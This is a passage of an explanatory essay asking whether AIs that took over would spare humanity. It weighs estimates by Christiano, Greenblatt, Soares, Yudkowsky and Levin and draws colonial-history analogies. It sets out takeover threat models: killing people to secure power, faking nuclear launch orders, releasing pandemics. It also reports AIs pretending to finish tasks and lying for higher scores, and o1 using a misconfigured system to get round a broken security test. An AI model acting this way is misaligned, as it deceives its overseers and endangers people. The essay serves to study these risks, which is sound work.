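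Christiano found one opposing argument compelling. Evolution shaped humans while they were still quite unintelligent, and might have removed their kindness if it had continued as they grew cleverer, whereas developers keep training an AI as it becomes more capable. He accepted that an AI will eventually stop being kind if it is trained for long enough in situations where kindness is a serious handicap, but he doubted that ordinary training penalises kindness in this way. He concluded that the sceptics' arguments might lower the chance of slight care to about 50 percent or somewhat less, but could not justify a figure near zero.

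Training has had mixed results since then. In *Ryan Greenblatt*, a Dwarkesh Podcast episode recorded in 2026, host Dwarkesh Patel argued that developers have far more control over an AI's character than parents have over a child's. He said developers can make millions of copies, test them in contrived situations, correct them in detail and give them what adds up to thousands of years of training in good behaviour. Greenblatt replied that AIs were still more likely than his human colleagues to pretend they had finished a task, although they were improving.

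Christiano has become more critical of the method he helped to invent. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton described it as a temporary fix, because it gives an AI a reason to score well on a task but does not teach it to genuinely help people. If so, kind behaviour in training is weak evidence of kind motives. But the argument requires much less than a trustworthy assistant, since an AI that lies to get a higher score could still prefer, by a trillionth, that people live.

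When the AI forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil debated the future of AI in late November, one of their main disagreements was how much the good manners of current AIs should reassure people, according to Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*.

### Others who might pay

An AI that did not care about humans might still spare them if someone else would reward it. Greenblatt mentions aliens that the AI might later meet and trade with, and acausal trade, in which parties who can never communicate each act on a prediction of what the other would do. In Christiano's example, humans who kept control of their AIs in some other part of reality could simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have taken over, and reward the ones that treat their humans well. An AI that could not tell whether it was in such a simulation would have a reason to be kind. Sparing humans would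 take so little of the AI's resources that only a tiny fraction of these aliens or distant humans would need to reward it, but the AI would have to accept this kind of reasoning, which Soares has called mumbo-jumbo.

### Greenblatt's estimates

Greenblatt thinks AIs that had taken over would be about 85 percent likely to have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, either because they cared about humans or because of trade. This is a guess that he does not argue for at length. He puts the chance that a small motive would not be enough at around 20 percent, because the AIs might be too impatient to accept even a month's delay, might be racing each other, or might never get round to such a minor aim. He therefore estimates a chance of about 70 percent (0.85 × 0.8) that a small motive exists and is enough.

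He then makes two small adjustments. He gives a 30 percent chance that the AIs would care enough to give up more than a thousandth of their resources, which would probably overcome most of the obstacles. That lowers the chance of falling short from 20 to about 15 percent. He also allows that the AIs might not want to expand rapidly at all. He ends up with a 25 percent chance that the expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15 percent chance that it kills everyone.

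The expansion is only one of the dangers he considers.

| Cause of death | How many die | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25 percent chance that a large share of people die | 15 percent |
| AIs that want people dead or drastically altered | 8 percent chance that many people die | 4 percent |
| The takeover itself | About 25 percent of people on average, if the expansion does not cause extinction | 5 percent |
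| All causes | About 50 percent of people on average | About 25 percent |

Extinction accounts for 25 percentage points of the 50 percent total. In the other 75 percent of cases, he expects about 35 percent of people to die, which adds roughly another 25 points.

The result for the expansion depends most on Greenblatt's 85 percent chance that AIs would care at least a little. A reader who commented under the essay accepted the basic reasoning but put that chance at no more than 10 to 15 percent, most of it from possible dealings with aliens. Using the reader's figure lowers the chance that a small motive exists and is enough from about 70 percent to about 10. The two forecasts differ only because Greenblatt and the reader disagree about what AIs will want, and neither has much direct evidence on that question.

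Even if slight care were certain and never fell short, it would remove only the first danger in the table. By Greenblatt's figure for the takeover alone, about a quarter of humanity would still die on average, because an AI fighting for power would gain much more from killing than a month's head start.

### Why takeover would still be a disaster

Nobody who makes this argument offers it as a reason to accept a takeover. In 2023 Christiano put the chance of a takeover killing billions at about 50 percent, and said the risk would be unacceptable at 10 percent or at 90. He objected to the claim that death was certain, because he thought it added little to the case against takeover and made the people who warned of it look unreasonable. Greenblatt likewise thinks moderate disagreements over the number of deaths should not change what anyone does now.

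Both have since said that a takeover could come soon. In the 2026 podcast Greenblatt put the chance of one by 2040 at around 35 or 40 percent. If his estimate of deaths still stands, that implies an expected loss of nearly a fifth of humanity. Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation in September 2026 and wrote then that he did not think the industry, OpenAI included, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level (Gibbs, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, 2026). According to a Chinese news report, he also said that most people might die if humans permanently lost control of superintelligence (凤凰网, *OpenAI新董事严厉警告*, 2026).

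In his first Hinton Lecture, two months later, Christiano said there was a high risk of takeover within three years, and "something like a coin flip" if development went on as fast as possible. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him at length. He thought it "reasonably likely many people would die" during the transition, or soon after it if nobody could keep the environment habitable. Even if people survived, he said, a takeover would be a kind of "end of human sovereignty and self-determination". A week later, in an interview published as *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the risk over the next year closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent. These statements are consistent with his 2023 position, though he is now more worried about how soon a takeover might come. He still describes mass death as likely but not certain.

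*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes what survival would be like in the most detail. It argues that AIs are likely to keep humanity alive on a tiny sliver of the reachable universe. Life there might be very good, since a superintelligence that decided to look after humans could do so with great skill. But a given amount of matter can support only so much computing, so no person could ever grow to match the most powerful AIs. In the very distant future the sliver's resources would run out, and the people who depended on them would die.

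The post therefore favours a long pause in AI development, and the small loss from delay supports this. If humanity waited 1,000 years before building superintelligence, it would lose about one five-millionth of the reachable universe and could then hope for a large part of the rest.

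## The case that AI would not care, or would care in the wrong way

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares agree that a superintelligent AI could keep humanity alive with a negligible share of its resources, but they still expect it to kill everyone. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and the essays on its website, they argue that an AI built with today's methods would probably not care about humans at all. If it did care a little, they think it would probably care about something other than people living as they would choose to live.

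### Bernard Arnault's $77

Some enthusiasts for rapid AI development say superintelligences would have no need of Earth because the solar system is so large. Yudkowsky responds in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* with the example of Bernard Arnault, the head of the luxury goods company LVMH. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would have to give up about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light to leave a gap for Earth. The same share of Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77, and he will not send a stranger $77 just because he would never miss it.

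The example is about an agent that does not care. Arnault's v for the stranger, the largest share of his fortune he would give up, is zero, so no c is low enough. Yudkowsky was claiming only that a powerful mind will not give up even a tiny part of its wealth for a goal that doesn't interest it, not that Arnault had never done any good. Arnault could spend $77 on an expensive cookie "if he wanted to", so whether he spends it depends almost entirely on whether he wants to. Spending at random would not help the stranger either, because Arnault's fortune would pay for about 2.2 billion gifts of $77 and there are far more than 2.2 billion things he could do with the money.

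So the example defeats the argument from the size of the solar system, but not the survival argument that starts from an AI that cares slightly about us. Nor is it good evidence that Arnault cares nothing for strangers. Giving $77 to everyone alive would take more than $600 billion, so he has to refuse nearly everyone, whereas an AI could spare humanity by leaving one gap in its solar collectors. When Notre-Dame burned in 2019, his family and company pledged €200 million to rebuild it, more than a thousandth of his $170 billion fortune. An AI might treat humanity as Arnault treats a stranger or as he treated Notre-Dame, and we cannot tell which from its wealth.

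Yudkowsky and Soares apply the point to energy in *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, an essay on the book's website. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. They argue that an AI would leave people that much energy only if it cared about the result more than about anything else it could do with the energy.

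That condition is too strict for an AI with many goals, each of which matters less the more it is satisfied. For such an AI, keeping people alive would only have to be worth more than the least valuable use of the Sun's light, and the Sun gives out enough for about 475 trillion uses of 800 gigawatts each. The condition holds for an AI with a goal it can never satisfy, because the last gigawatt is then worth as much as the first. Yudkowsky expects this second kind of AI, arguing that if training gives an AI a hundred strange goals, at least one of them will probably always benefit from a little more energy.

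The economic rule of comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that people could buy their sunlight by trading with the AI. The rule shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia and Sylvania each want thirty hot dogs and thirty buns, and Freedonia makes both faster. If Freedonia swaps thirty buns for fifteen hot dogs, its work falls from 26 hours to 25 and Sylvania's from 50 to 45. But the rule assumes that both countries go on existing. Horses still had some use after the car arrived, but their work was often worth less than their hay. Nor does the rule show that Europeans would have grown richer by trading with Native Americans than by taking their land. The United States expected more from the gold in the Black Hills than from anything the Sioux could sell.

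Yudkowsky also has to explain why an AI would want all the Sun's light when a little would do. He points to a security test of OpenAI's model o1 in 2024. The software that o1 had to break into failed to start because of a bug in the test. The model scanned the network, found a badly configured control system, and used it to start a new copy of the software that printed the secret text the model was looking for. Yudkowsky argues that training on hard problems produces this persistence, and that a company with an easygoing AI would replace it with a more profitable one. An easygoing AI might also build a successor that was not easygoing.

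*Humble Superintelligence* (2026), a blog post replying to the book, accepts that there is a significant chance of extinction but proposes that developers aim for a humble and cautious superintelligence. The two positions are compatible because Yudkowsky describes what he expects commercial competition to produce, while the post describes what developers could choose to build instead.

### Where human kindness came from

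In *Human Values Are Contingent*, Yudkowsky and Soares trace human kindness to a series of accidents. Early humans had to predict one another, and because their brains were much alike, evolution could have them do it by pretending to be the other person and seeing what they felt like doing. The pretence also affects our own feelings, so we wince when someone else drops a rock on their toe. Our ancestors were also not clever enough to work out exactly who was related to whom or who owed a favour, so feelings for family, friends and allies blurred into general goodwill. Aliens who were better at mathematics before they formed large groups might have cared for each relative in proportion to shared genes, and for nobody else.

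An AI has no brain like ours to use as a template for understanding people, so it has to learn about them from the outside. It can't understand a hurt toe by imagining its own toe hurting. The essay compares expecting an AI to work like us to knowing only human arms and expecting a robot arm to be soft and full of blood. *Maybe no matter what goal you train on, you get kindness out?* makes the same point with a submarine, which moves through water without swimming.

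Yudkowsky and Soares add culture to the list of accidents. They think slavery mostly ended partly because Christians believed God had made all people equal, and they doubt that humanity would have reached the same view whatever its history. Britain's campaign against the slave trade gives this some support, since Kaufmann and Pape concluded that sympathy alone could not have made Britons sacrifice so much. But most Britons already thought slavery wrong before the Dissenters organised. Religion explains why some people would sacrifice a great deal, but the argument that an AI would let humans survive because doing so would take few resources needs only the weak disapproval that came first. Britain was a Christian country throughout, though, so we cannot tell from its history whether weak disapproval needed religion too.

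Soares gives a more general argument in *niceness is unnatural*. Kindness helped our ancestors have more children, probably by making them trusted allies. A different mind could win allies through a record of honesty, by making its thinking easy to inspect, or by merging with them completely. Even a mind that adopted some of its allies' goals would have to settle how far to adopt them, how long to be patient with someone who cheats, and what counts as cheating. Humans settle these questions in one very particular way, and Soares thinks a mind that settled them differently would probably not have anything we would recognise as kindness.

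Christiano replied to two explanations of human kindness. The first is that it may be an instinct for kin and babies that misfires. He said AI training could misfire in the same way, because developers reward AIs for doing what people like and for appearing kind. The second is that kindness may be a side effect of fitting the plan for a brain into a small genome. He replied that AI training has crude shortcuts of its own, and that he had seen no good argument that one set of shortcuts leads to kindness and the other does not. He also doubted the second explanation for humans, because they can easily tell kin from strangers and the strong from the weak, yet care a little about all of them.

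Sceptics also say that kindness is one goal among countless possible ones, so a typical mind should give it far less than a trillionth of its resources. Christiano again cited humans as a counterexample. One example is weak evidence, but he thought the claim that kindness must be rare had even weaker support, because it rests on a guess about minds that nobody has observed.

Yudkowsky expects training to shape AIs' goals much as evolution shaped human appetites. Our ancestors evolved a taste for sugar and fat because it led them to nutritious food, but people with modern technology satisfy that taste with ice cream. An AI rewarded for kind behaviour might likewise want something that only coincided with kindness during training. Christiano found this inconsistent, because human kindness survived the move from small bands to modern cities even though the pressures that produced it look weaker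 than those on AIs. He saw no reason to expect the kindness of AIs to vanish when their circumstances changed. He understood Yudkowsky to give aliens about a 5 percent chance of being kind and AIs almost no chance, which he thought far too low.

Researchers disagree about why mammals have empathy. Beren Millidge argued in 2023 that it follows naturally from the way mammal brains learn what is rewarding, without evolution having to invent it. *Against empathy-by-default* replies that brains readily learn to value similar things differently, just as someone can like feta and dislike tofu. Millidge's view would mean that human empathy took less luck than Yudkowsky and Soares suppose. But if the reply is right, something in our evolution had to stop our brains from learning that another person's pain is not our own, and an AI would need an equivalent to have empathy.

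Christiano found only one opposing argument compelling, which is that training continues after an AI has become clever. That argument applies wherever the AI's kindness came from. For early humans, goodwill towards everyone was often the best available guide to action. An AI that could predict the result of each act would not need the feeling, and if the feeling ever lowered its score, training would favour versions without it. Training an AI to answer people's questions does not select against kindness, but training it to bargain hard or attack computer networks might.

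Soares worries that an AI could also discard its kindness by thinking about it. In his example, an AI has learned to be nice only when a smiling human is in front of its camera. When it notices that it treats distant people differently, it could extend its niceness to everyone or drop it. People usually resolve such a conflict by extending their concern, but Soares sees no reason to expect an AI to do the same.

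Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, made a similar point to Christiano. He noted that people once cared about the gods in the sky, and that their descendants stopped because they came to think "gods" was not a useful way to describe the world, not because they decided to be cruel to them. An AI that understood far more than we do might come to think the same of "the preferences of people alive today". Greenblatt replied that if this were true of minds in general, humans who thought for long enough would let humanity die out and use its resources for something else, which he found implausible.

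The slave owners of the American South also argued themselves out of a scruple, but they had a fortune in slaves to protect. An AI would gain almost nothing by persuading itself that humans do not matter. The slave owners' example therefore gives little support to Soares, who expects an AI to drop its kindness while tidying up its goals, without any selfish motive.

### Pseudokindness

In a comment under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares said he thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something rather like humans, but he does not expect that to save us.

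Soares uses the word "pseudokindness" for spending some of one's resources on satisfying the preferences of whatever weaker beings exist. He avoids "kindness" because it suggests much more. A micro-pseudokind mind spends a millionth of its resources this way, and a pico-pseudokind mind spends a trillionth. He agreed with Christiano that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on people's preferences in precisely the right way, people alive now would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future. But he thinks there are very many ways to satisfy preferences, and that most of them would ruin us. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, also from the book's website, gives seven examples.

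| How an AI might understand "people getting what they want" | What could follow |
|---|---|
| Grant any wish, within a small budget of energy and matter | Humanity dies the first time someone wishes for it |
| Keep people apart and grant each one's wishes | All but the most cautious ruin their minds or lives |
| Satisfy every preference people seem to have, on one small world | Hatred and revenge fill the world with pain |
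| Govern by the values of the 2020s | People can never act on anything they learn later |
| Let humanity develop, but steer it | People slowly become what the AI prefers |
| Count nearly all living things as people | A paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals |
| Turn everyone into uploads and leave them alone | The first people to master the simulation rule it for ever |

Yudkowsky and Soares mostly expect an AI not to care about humans, and if it did, they expect an outcome stranger than any of these. Soares argues that an AI that satisfied only a baby's current preferences might never let it grow up. He thinks the safe version is to give people what they would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, which Yudkowsky calls coherent extrapolated volition. An AI could work out what that was, but it would also have to prefer this interpretation of people's preferences to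 all the others.

An AI's other goals would also affect what it preserved. People who love nature would probably still get rid of the mosquitoes that kill children if they could, or at least give an anaesthetic to animals that parasites eat alive. Soares said he might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of all the fish in the world, but not if the same $5 could help the fish develop until they learned the meaning of friendship. He therefore doubts that even humans are micro-pseudokind. An AI might likewise set aside a small amount of resources for humans, then find something similar to humans that it would rather use them on.

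This objection differs from the claim that an AI would not care. Here v is greater than c, so the AI accepts the cost of restraint, but it ends up with something other than the people who were there before. Lowering c further would not change that outcome.

Christiano thought this misdescribed how caring works, because most people who try to help some creatures will try something else if the creatures hate it. He imagined a weaker species discussing humans before we arrive. One member says humans care a tiny bit and gain nothing from murder, so they may leave the species alone with a trillionth of the universe. Another insists that humans will remake its society in a way as bad as murder. Christiano found the first view far more plausible. He thought respect for others usually includes respect for their independence, so caring for them well doesn't require a perfect theory of what they would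 want on reflection.

Soares answered that the creatures might not object. They could agree to each step and end up somewhere they would have refused at the start, as a teenager with great power might permanently commit to a foolish philosophy. Still, the exchange made him slightly more inclined to think that an AI might keep people and warp them instead of killing them. He said that Christiano's argument supported assigning this outcome a probability of at least one in a thousand.

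### What counts as being spared

An AI that left Earth intact would clearly have spared humanity. If it instead let the oceans boil and kept people in a shelter, they would survive but lose the rest of the living world. Yudkowsky and Soares call such a shelter a terrarium, and would regard it as a tragedy on a cosmic scale even if everyone inside were happy, because humanity could have spread across the stars.

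Uploads are harder to classify. Soares said most people he met doubted that an upload would be them. If factories destroyed their bodies and an AI later ran copies of their brains, most would call that death. He therefore leaves out the copies when he tells people that everyone will die. Christiano thought this could mislead people. Soares partly agreed and considered adding a footnote. He also refuses to count an "optimized" imitation of humanity as survival.

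Greenblatt's broad definition of death is close to Soares's, so their disagreement is mostly not about wording. Greenblatt puts the chance of extinction after a takeover at about 25 percent, while Soares was unsure whether his confidence that people would end up dead should exceed 90 percent.

*Humble Superintelligence* suggests that a superintelligent AI might itself be humanity's worthy descendant. On that view, humanity could in some sense survive even if everyone now alive died.

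How much an AI cares can decide which of these outcomes people get. By the earlier estimates, an AI willing to give up to five trillionths of its resources could keep everyone as uploads, but delaying a month to protect living people would take more than that. Christiano accepted that the distinction mattered if the AI would give up only a trillionth, but he did not think people had to die if it would give up a billionth.

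### Saving children by remaking them

Christiano believes that most people stop helping others who object to the help. The United States government's schools for Native American children are a hard test of that belief. In 1819 Congress passed the Civilization Fund Act, which provided $10,000 a year to prevent the "further decline and final extinction" of the tribes and to teach them "the habits and arts of civilization". The Interior Department's *Federal Indian Boarding School Initiative Investigative Report* (Newland, 2024) identified 417 federal boarding schools that operated between 1819 and 1969.

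By the late 1870s federal officials wanted to separate Native children from their families and end tribal identity. Richard Henry Pratt, an army officer who belonged to a movement that called itself the Friends of the Indians, founded the best-known boarding school for this purpose at Carlisle, Pennsylvania, in 1879. He wanted Native people to live, but to stop being Native. In *Kill the Indian, and Save the Man*, a speech to a conference on charity in 1892, he said a great general had called the only good Indian a dead one. Pratt agreed only in the sense that "all the Indian there is in the race should be dead". His alternative to massacre was to "kill the Indian in him, and save the man".

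Many of the families objected. In December 1890 soldiers entered Hopi villages in Arizona and took 104 children to a boarding school. When Hopi leaders refused to send more in 1894, two cavalry companies with rapid-fire guns arrested 19 of them, and the government held them on Alcatraz Island until September 1895. Refusals like this did not persuade officials to try something else. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote in a 2023 Supreme Court opinion, which Newland quotes, that officials had noticed the strong affection between Native parents and children and set out to eliminate it by breaking up families.

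Newland found records of at least 973 children who died while enrolled, and 74 burial sites at 65 schools. He says the true number is higher, because some records are missing and the count leaves out 1,025 other institutions, including church boarding schools that received no federal money. The Washington Post counted 3,104 deaths between 1828 and 1970. Newland's researchers could name only 18,624 of the children who attended, so nobody can work out a reliable death rate from these figures. The report also describes physical, sexual and emotional abuse. A 1951 photograph shows the only showers in the girls' dormitory at a Montana school, which were in an unheated basement and could not be used in the coldest part of winter.

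A shortage of money does not explain the policy itself. Newland estimates Congress made available more than $23.3 billion in 2023 dollars between 1871 and 1969, or about $235 million a year, though this includes similar institutions and other assimilation programmes. Better funding might have saved lives by paying for heat and doctors, but it would also have removed more children from their families, which was the purpose of the schools. Soares fears something similar from an AI that cares about humans but prefers an edited version of them.

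The officials' motives were mixed, however. In the Department of the Interior's *Secretary Haaland Announces Major Milestones for Federal Indian Boarding School Initiative* (2024), Newland said that federal policies "set out to break us, obtain our territories, and destroy our cultures". To the extent that officials wanted land, the schools are an example of profitable harm and are weak evidence about misdirected care. But the language of the 1819 act and Pratt's speech suggests that at least some of the people behind the schools thought they were rescuing the children.

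An AI could do worse than these officials or better. Pratt and the children had in common nearly everything that makes a life recognisably human, and he wanted them to grow up, work and have families. An AI's idea of an improved human might be much further from ours. The schools also failed to destroy the tribes, partly because the government was not very good at it, and a superintelligence that wanted to remake people would presumably succeed. But it would have no reason to let them die of neglect along the way, so the deaths at the schools are weaker evidence about AI than the forced remaking of the children.

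The United States eventually changed course in 1978, when Congress passed the Indian Child Welfare Act after the House of Representatives described the separation of Native children from their families as perhaps the most destructive aspect of Native American life. By then Native Americans could vote, testify and go to court. After a takeover, humans would have no such power over an AI that had misunderstood what they wanted.

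Rulers with scruples did not always try to remake people. Lord Glenelg gave the Xhosa back their land and made treaties with their chiefs, which is closer to what Christiano expects, although leaving the Xhosa alone also saved Britain money. But some of the missionaries who influenced and supported him hoped to convert the Xhosa. These two cases suggest that people who care about a weaker group sometimes leave it alone and sometimes remake it. This counts against Christiano's confidence that helpers will listen, and against Soares's suspicion that helpers always want to improve the people they help.

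### Slavery abolished only in law

British officials also met the demand to end slavery in India in a way that did little for the slaves. The 1833 act that freed slaves in the West Indies excluded the territories of the East India Company, which then governed British India. One British official estimated that India had eight or nine million slaves in 1841. The Company's government then passed Act V of 1843, which barred courts from enforcing claims to own a person and barred officials from selling people to recover rent or taxes. But the act did not make owning a slave a crime, and it gave the slaves no land. Owners received no compensation, since the government had not formally taken anything from them.

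A slave who knew about the act and had somewhere to go could now leave. Many had neither land nor other work, and went on labouring for the same families. Landlords also held workers by lending them money they could never repay, and the debt often passed to the workers' children. India did not outlaw this bonded labour nationwide until 1976.

Frederick Lugard, who conquered Northern Nigeria for Britain between 1900 and 1903, used a similar method there. The historians Paul Lovejoy and Jan Hogendorn estimate that the region had between 1 million and 2.5 million slaves. Lugard banned slave raiding and trading, ended the legal status of slavery, and declared that children born after March 1901 were free. But he feared that if slaves left in large numbers, farming would be ruined and the Muslim emirs he meant to govern through would turn against Britain. His officials therefore discouraged slaves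 from leaving and made it hard for runaways to get land. They expected most slaves to buy their freedom, often by paying their owners for years. Many thousands ran away anyway. Britain did not declare everyone in Northern Nigeria free until 1936.

Both colonial governments could tell the British public that their courts no longer recognised slavery. That satisfied much of the objection in Britain, where few people would ever meet a slave from Malabar or Kano. The slaves needed land, wages and the freedom to leave, which would have required much more from the governments. The wrong kind of care and the cost of restraint both worked against the slaves, because officials who were content with ending slavery in law had no reason to spend more.

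An AI with slight care might make the same choice. If it only wanted humanity to survive, it might be as satisfied with a set of uploads as with eight billion living people, and uploads would take fewer resources. This worry is stronger for an AI that cares about humanity in the abstract, as many British voters cared about slavery, than for one that cares about particular people and checks how they are.

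The comparison fails because Lugard had much more to lose than an AI would. He thought that real freedom would endanger both his revenue and his control of the country, so even an official who wanted it badly might have settled for less. An AI would need only about 14 trillionths more of its resources to spare living people than to copy them. If it preferred living people even slightly, and valued that preference more than the extra resources, it would have no need to settle for copies.

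## When sparing humans would not be cheap

The estimate that sparing humanity would take about 15 trillionths of an AI's resources applies to an AI that has already won, has no rivals and can wait a month. An AI that is still fighting for control, racing other AIs or in a hurry might have to give up vastly more. Christiano and Greenblatt both accept this. In 2023 Christiano thought an AI was less likely to kill everyone out of pure indifference than because of a war with other AIs, a struggle to overcome human resistance, or goals that conflicted with human survival.

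### Killing to win

A weak AI could threaten people to make them back down, and might have to carry out the threats. Killing people might also be the only way it could make sure they couldn't fight back.

Suppose an AI has a 98 percent chance of taking and keeping power if it spares people, and a 99 percent chance if it kills them. Sparing them would reduce the resources it expects to own by about 1 percent, nearly 700 million times what it would lose from a month's delay. An AI willing to give up at most a billionth of its resources for humans would spare them only if killing them raised its chance of success by less than about one in a billion.

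If killing people would lower the AI's chance of winning by a percentage point, however, it would spare them even if it cared nothing for them. So while the outcome is in doubt, whether an AI kills people depends almost entirely on whether killing helps it win, and caring slightly about them would hardly ever change its decision.

In the discussion under his Redwood Research essay, Greenblatt leaned towards thinking that mass killing would often not help. He was moderately persuaded by a comparison with human coups, which usually kill a small share of the population because avoiding bloodshed is often the best way to win. Critics answered that coup leaders want subjects and fear foreign sanctions, while an AI would need neither subjects nor trade. Greenblatt pointed to *AI 2027*, a forecast that Kokotajlo and others wrote as a story. By its end, the AI is so strong that killing people barely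 changes its odds. At any earlier point, a massacre would have provoked a response, and the AI could gain power by waiting instead.

Another reader suggested that an AI with enough robots to rebuild could start a nuclear war by faking launch orders. Greenblatt guessed that such a war would kill less than a quarter of humanity, and the reader agreed that his own figure was too high. An AI that only needed to break human resistance might gain little by killing 90 percent of people instead of 30, though Greenblatt called this an open question.

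His argument is weaker if there are many rogue AIs. Their situations would differ, and a pandemic could follow if even one of them stood to gain from releasing it. If ten AIs each had an independent 10 percent chance of being in that position, there would be about a 65 percent chance that at least one was. Failed takeover attempts could also kill many people.

### Few deaths or almost everyone

John Clark Levin, a writer on AI, replied to Greenblatt in 2026 that the result would probably be either relatively few deaths or extinction. He argued that people who saw that the oceans were about to boil would resist desperately, and would either defeat the AI before it became too strong or give it a reason to exterminate them.

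Levin also argued that societies limit the damage from an attack until their defences fail, and then they collapse. Hospitals keep pandemic deaths down until they have too many patients, and an army can protect civilians from genocide until it loses. Most airliner accidents kill nobody, but about half of those that kill anyone kill everyone on board. Levin thought that, similarly, few combinations of an AI's power and intentions would kill around half of humanity, since an AI able to kill that many would soon be able to kill everyone many times over. He also doubted that a rogue AI would weigh trade-offs rationally, because current AIs that defy people often seem to have slipped into a delusional or malicious persona.

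| Outcome | Levin's estimate |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 percent of people die | 63 percent |
| Between 1 and 99 percent die | 8 percent |
| Extinction, or a tiny remnant kept in zoo-like conditions | 29 percent |

Levin estimated that a takeover would kill about 89 percent of humanity in expectation, compared with Greenblatt's 50 percent. Levin's figure follows if none of the cases with few deaths involves a takeover and the middle cases kill half of humanity on average, since (29 + 4) ÷ 37 is about 0.89. This calculation gives no probability to a takeover that nearly everyone survives, which is the outcome predicted by the argument that AIs would spare humans because doing so takes few resources.

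His reasons do not fully support that. Human resistance matters most before a secure takeover. Afterward, people would have no armies to send against the AI, and an AI that followed Greenblatt's plan would move them into shelters before the oceans boiled. Levin thinks few AIs would care enough to disarm people without killing them but too little to mind killing billions by accident. That is a good argument that a takeover is unlikely to kill a large part of humanity and stop there. It does not rule out an AI that spares everyone, because once people are harmless, protecting all of them takes little more than protecting some.

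Greenblatt's average of 50 percent also doesn't require a world in which half of humanity dies, since a mixture of takeovers that kill almost no one and takeovers that kill almost everyone could produce it. The airliner comparison is also weak here, because an AI could choose how many people die in a takeover, while nobody chooses how many passengers die in a crash.

Greenblatt became more pessimistic during the discussion of his essay. His estimate of the chance that the industrial expansion would kill most people rose from about 25 percent to about 35 percent, and his estimate for something effectively like extinction rose from 15 percent to about 25 percent. He said much of the change came from uncertainty about what should count as extinction.

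### Māori and Aboriginal Australians

Empires sometimes made terms with people who could fight, though Levin expects resistance to end in extermination unless it succeeds. Claire Zabel, a grantmaker who works on risks from AI, considers two British cases in *Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts*, based on what she describes as brief reading. Britain signed the Treaty of Waitangi with many Māori chiefs in New Zealand in 1840, but it treated Australia as land belonging to nobody.

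Zabel thinks the difference came partly from the Māori's greater ability to fight back. They had traded for firearms and built sophisticated fortifications, and they could field larger forces than the small, mostly nomadic Aboriginal groups. They also had chiefs with whom Britain could negotiate, and they were useful trading partners. But Zabel adds that Britain settled New Zealand about fifty years after Australia, by which time its treatment of Aboriginal Australians had become an embarrassment and the campaign against slavery had made officials more uneasy about conquest.

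The early history of Australia supports her point about resistance. In 1768 the British government told James Cook to take possession of inhabited land only with the consent of the people living there. After the voyage, a committee looking for a place to send convicts asked Joseph Banks, Cook's naturalist, whether the inhabitants could stop 500 men from settling. Banks said no and predicted that the inhabitants would soon abandon the country. In 1787 the government ordered the first governor to land, secure his people against attack and start farming. The orders did not mention consent. By contrast, Henry Knox, the first United States Secretary of War, advised Congress to buy out Native Americans' land claims cheaply, because fighting over them "may cost much blood and infinitely more money".

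In 1839 Lord Normanby, who had succeeded Glenelg as colonial secretary, treated New South Wales and New Zealand differently, though he presumably had the same scruples in both cases. He told the governor of New South Wales that land not yet granted to settlers belonged to the Crown, but he instructed William Hobson, the naval officer he was sending to New Zealand, to obtain the consent of the Māori before Britain claimed their country.

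Restraint would also have put more at risk in Australia than in New Zealand, though. By 1839 settlers had held Australian land for half a century, and recognising Aboriginal ownership would have put all their titles in doubt. Many Britons also believed that only people who farmed could own land, and they knew that the Māori farmed but thought that Aboriginal Australians did not. In 1835 the Colonial Office told the commissioners of the new colony of South Australia to respect Aboriginal ownership. The commissioners promised to protect it "wherever such right may be found to exist", but then let settlers take the land, and an official reserved small plots for its Aboriginal owners.

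Historians are wary of drawing a general rule from the contrast. Bain Attwood, in *Empire and the Making of Native Title*, argues that whether Britain made a treaty depended largely on the particular circumstances in which Europeans first met each people and began colonising. *Stealing Australia and Buying New Zealand* (2025), Quillette's review of the book, quotes his view that the process was "halting, contingent and ultimately reliant on a large degree of chance". Attwood thinks officials cared more about their practical aims than about legal doctrines. This fits Zabel's explanation, because having to conquer the Māori would have seriously hindered those aims. But if chance mattered as much as Attwood says, another people as strong as the Māori might not have got a treaty.

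The treaty did not protect the Māori for long. By the late 1850s settlers outnumbered them, and a movement led by a Māori king was refusing to sell land. In 1863 the colonial government invaded the Waikato region, where the movement was strongest, and eventually sent about 14,000 troops against some 4,000 Māori. It then confiscated more than 1.2 million hectares across the country to punish tribes it considered rebels. The New Zealand Wars killed about 2,150 Māori and 745 people on the government's side. The Māori remained a legally recognized people, but they lost most of their land.

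In 1840, Māori strength made an agreement cheaper for Britain than a war. Twenty years later the government was much stronger, and it used Māori resistance as grounds for taking their land. In Tasmania, Zabel notes, British reprisals for Aboriginal resistance contributed to something close to genocide. Peaceful groups did not keep their land either. The power to resist seems to have led to restraint only when it made war look expensive and the stronger side could get much of what it wanted by agreement.

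People facing an AI might meet those conditions for a short time. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* applies an explanation of war by the political scientist James Fearon, who argued that rational parties may fight because they cannot trust each other to keep a bargain. An AI whose power was growing quickly would have less reason each month to honour its promises, as the colonial government had after 1840. Unlike British ministers, who did not fear conquest by the Māori, an AI in the middle of a takeover might well fear that people would shut it down, which would give it a reason to attack early.

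Some peoples won better terms by making themselves useful. The Tlaxcala, old enemies of the Aztecs, joined the Spanish invasion of Mexico and gained exemptions from tribute and the right to bear arms. Greenblatt thinks an AI might also spare people during a transition to keep human allies, but that would help people only while the AI needed them. Zabel concluded that, even with hindsight, it is often unclear which strategy would have served the weaker side best.

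### Guarding the survivors

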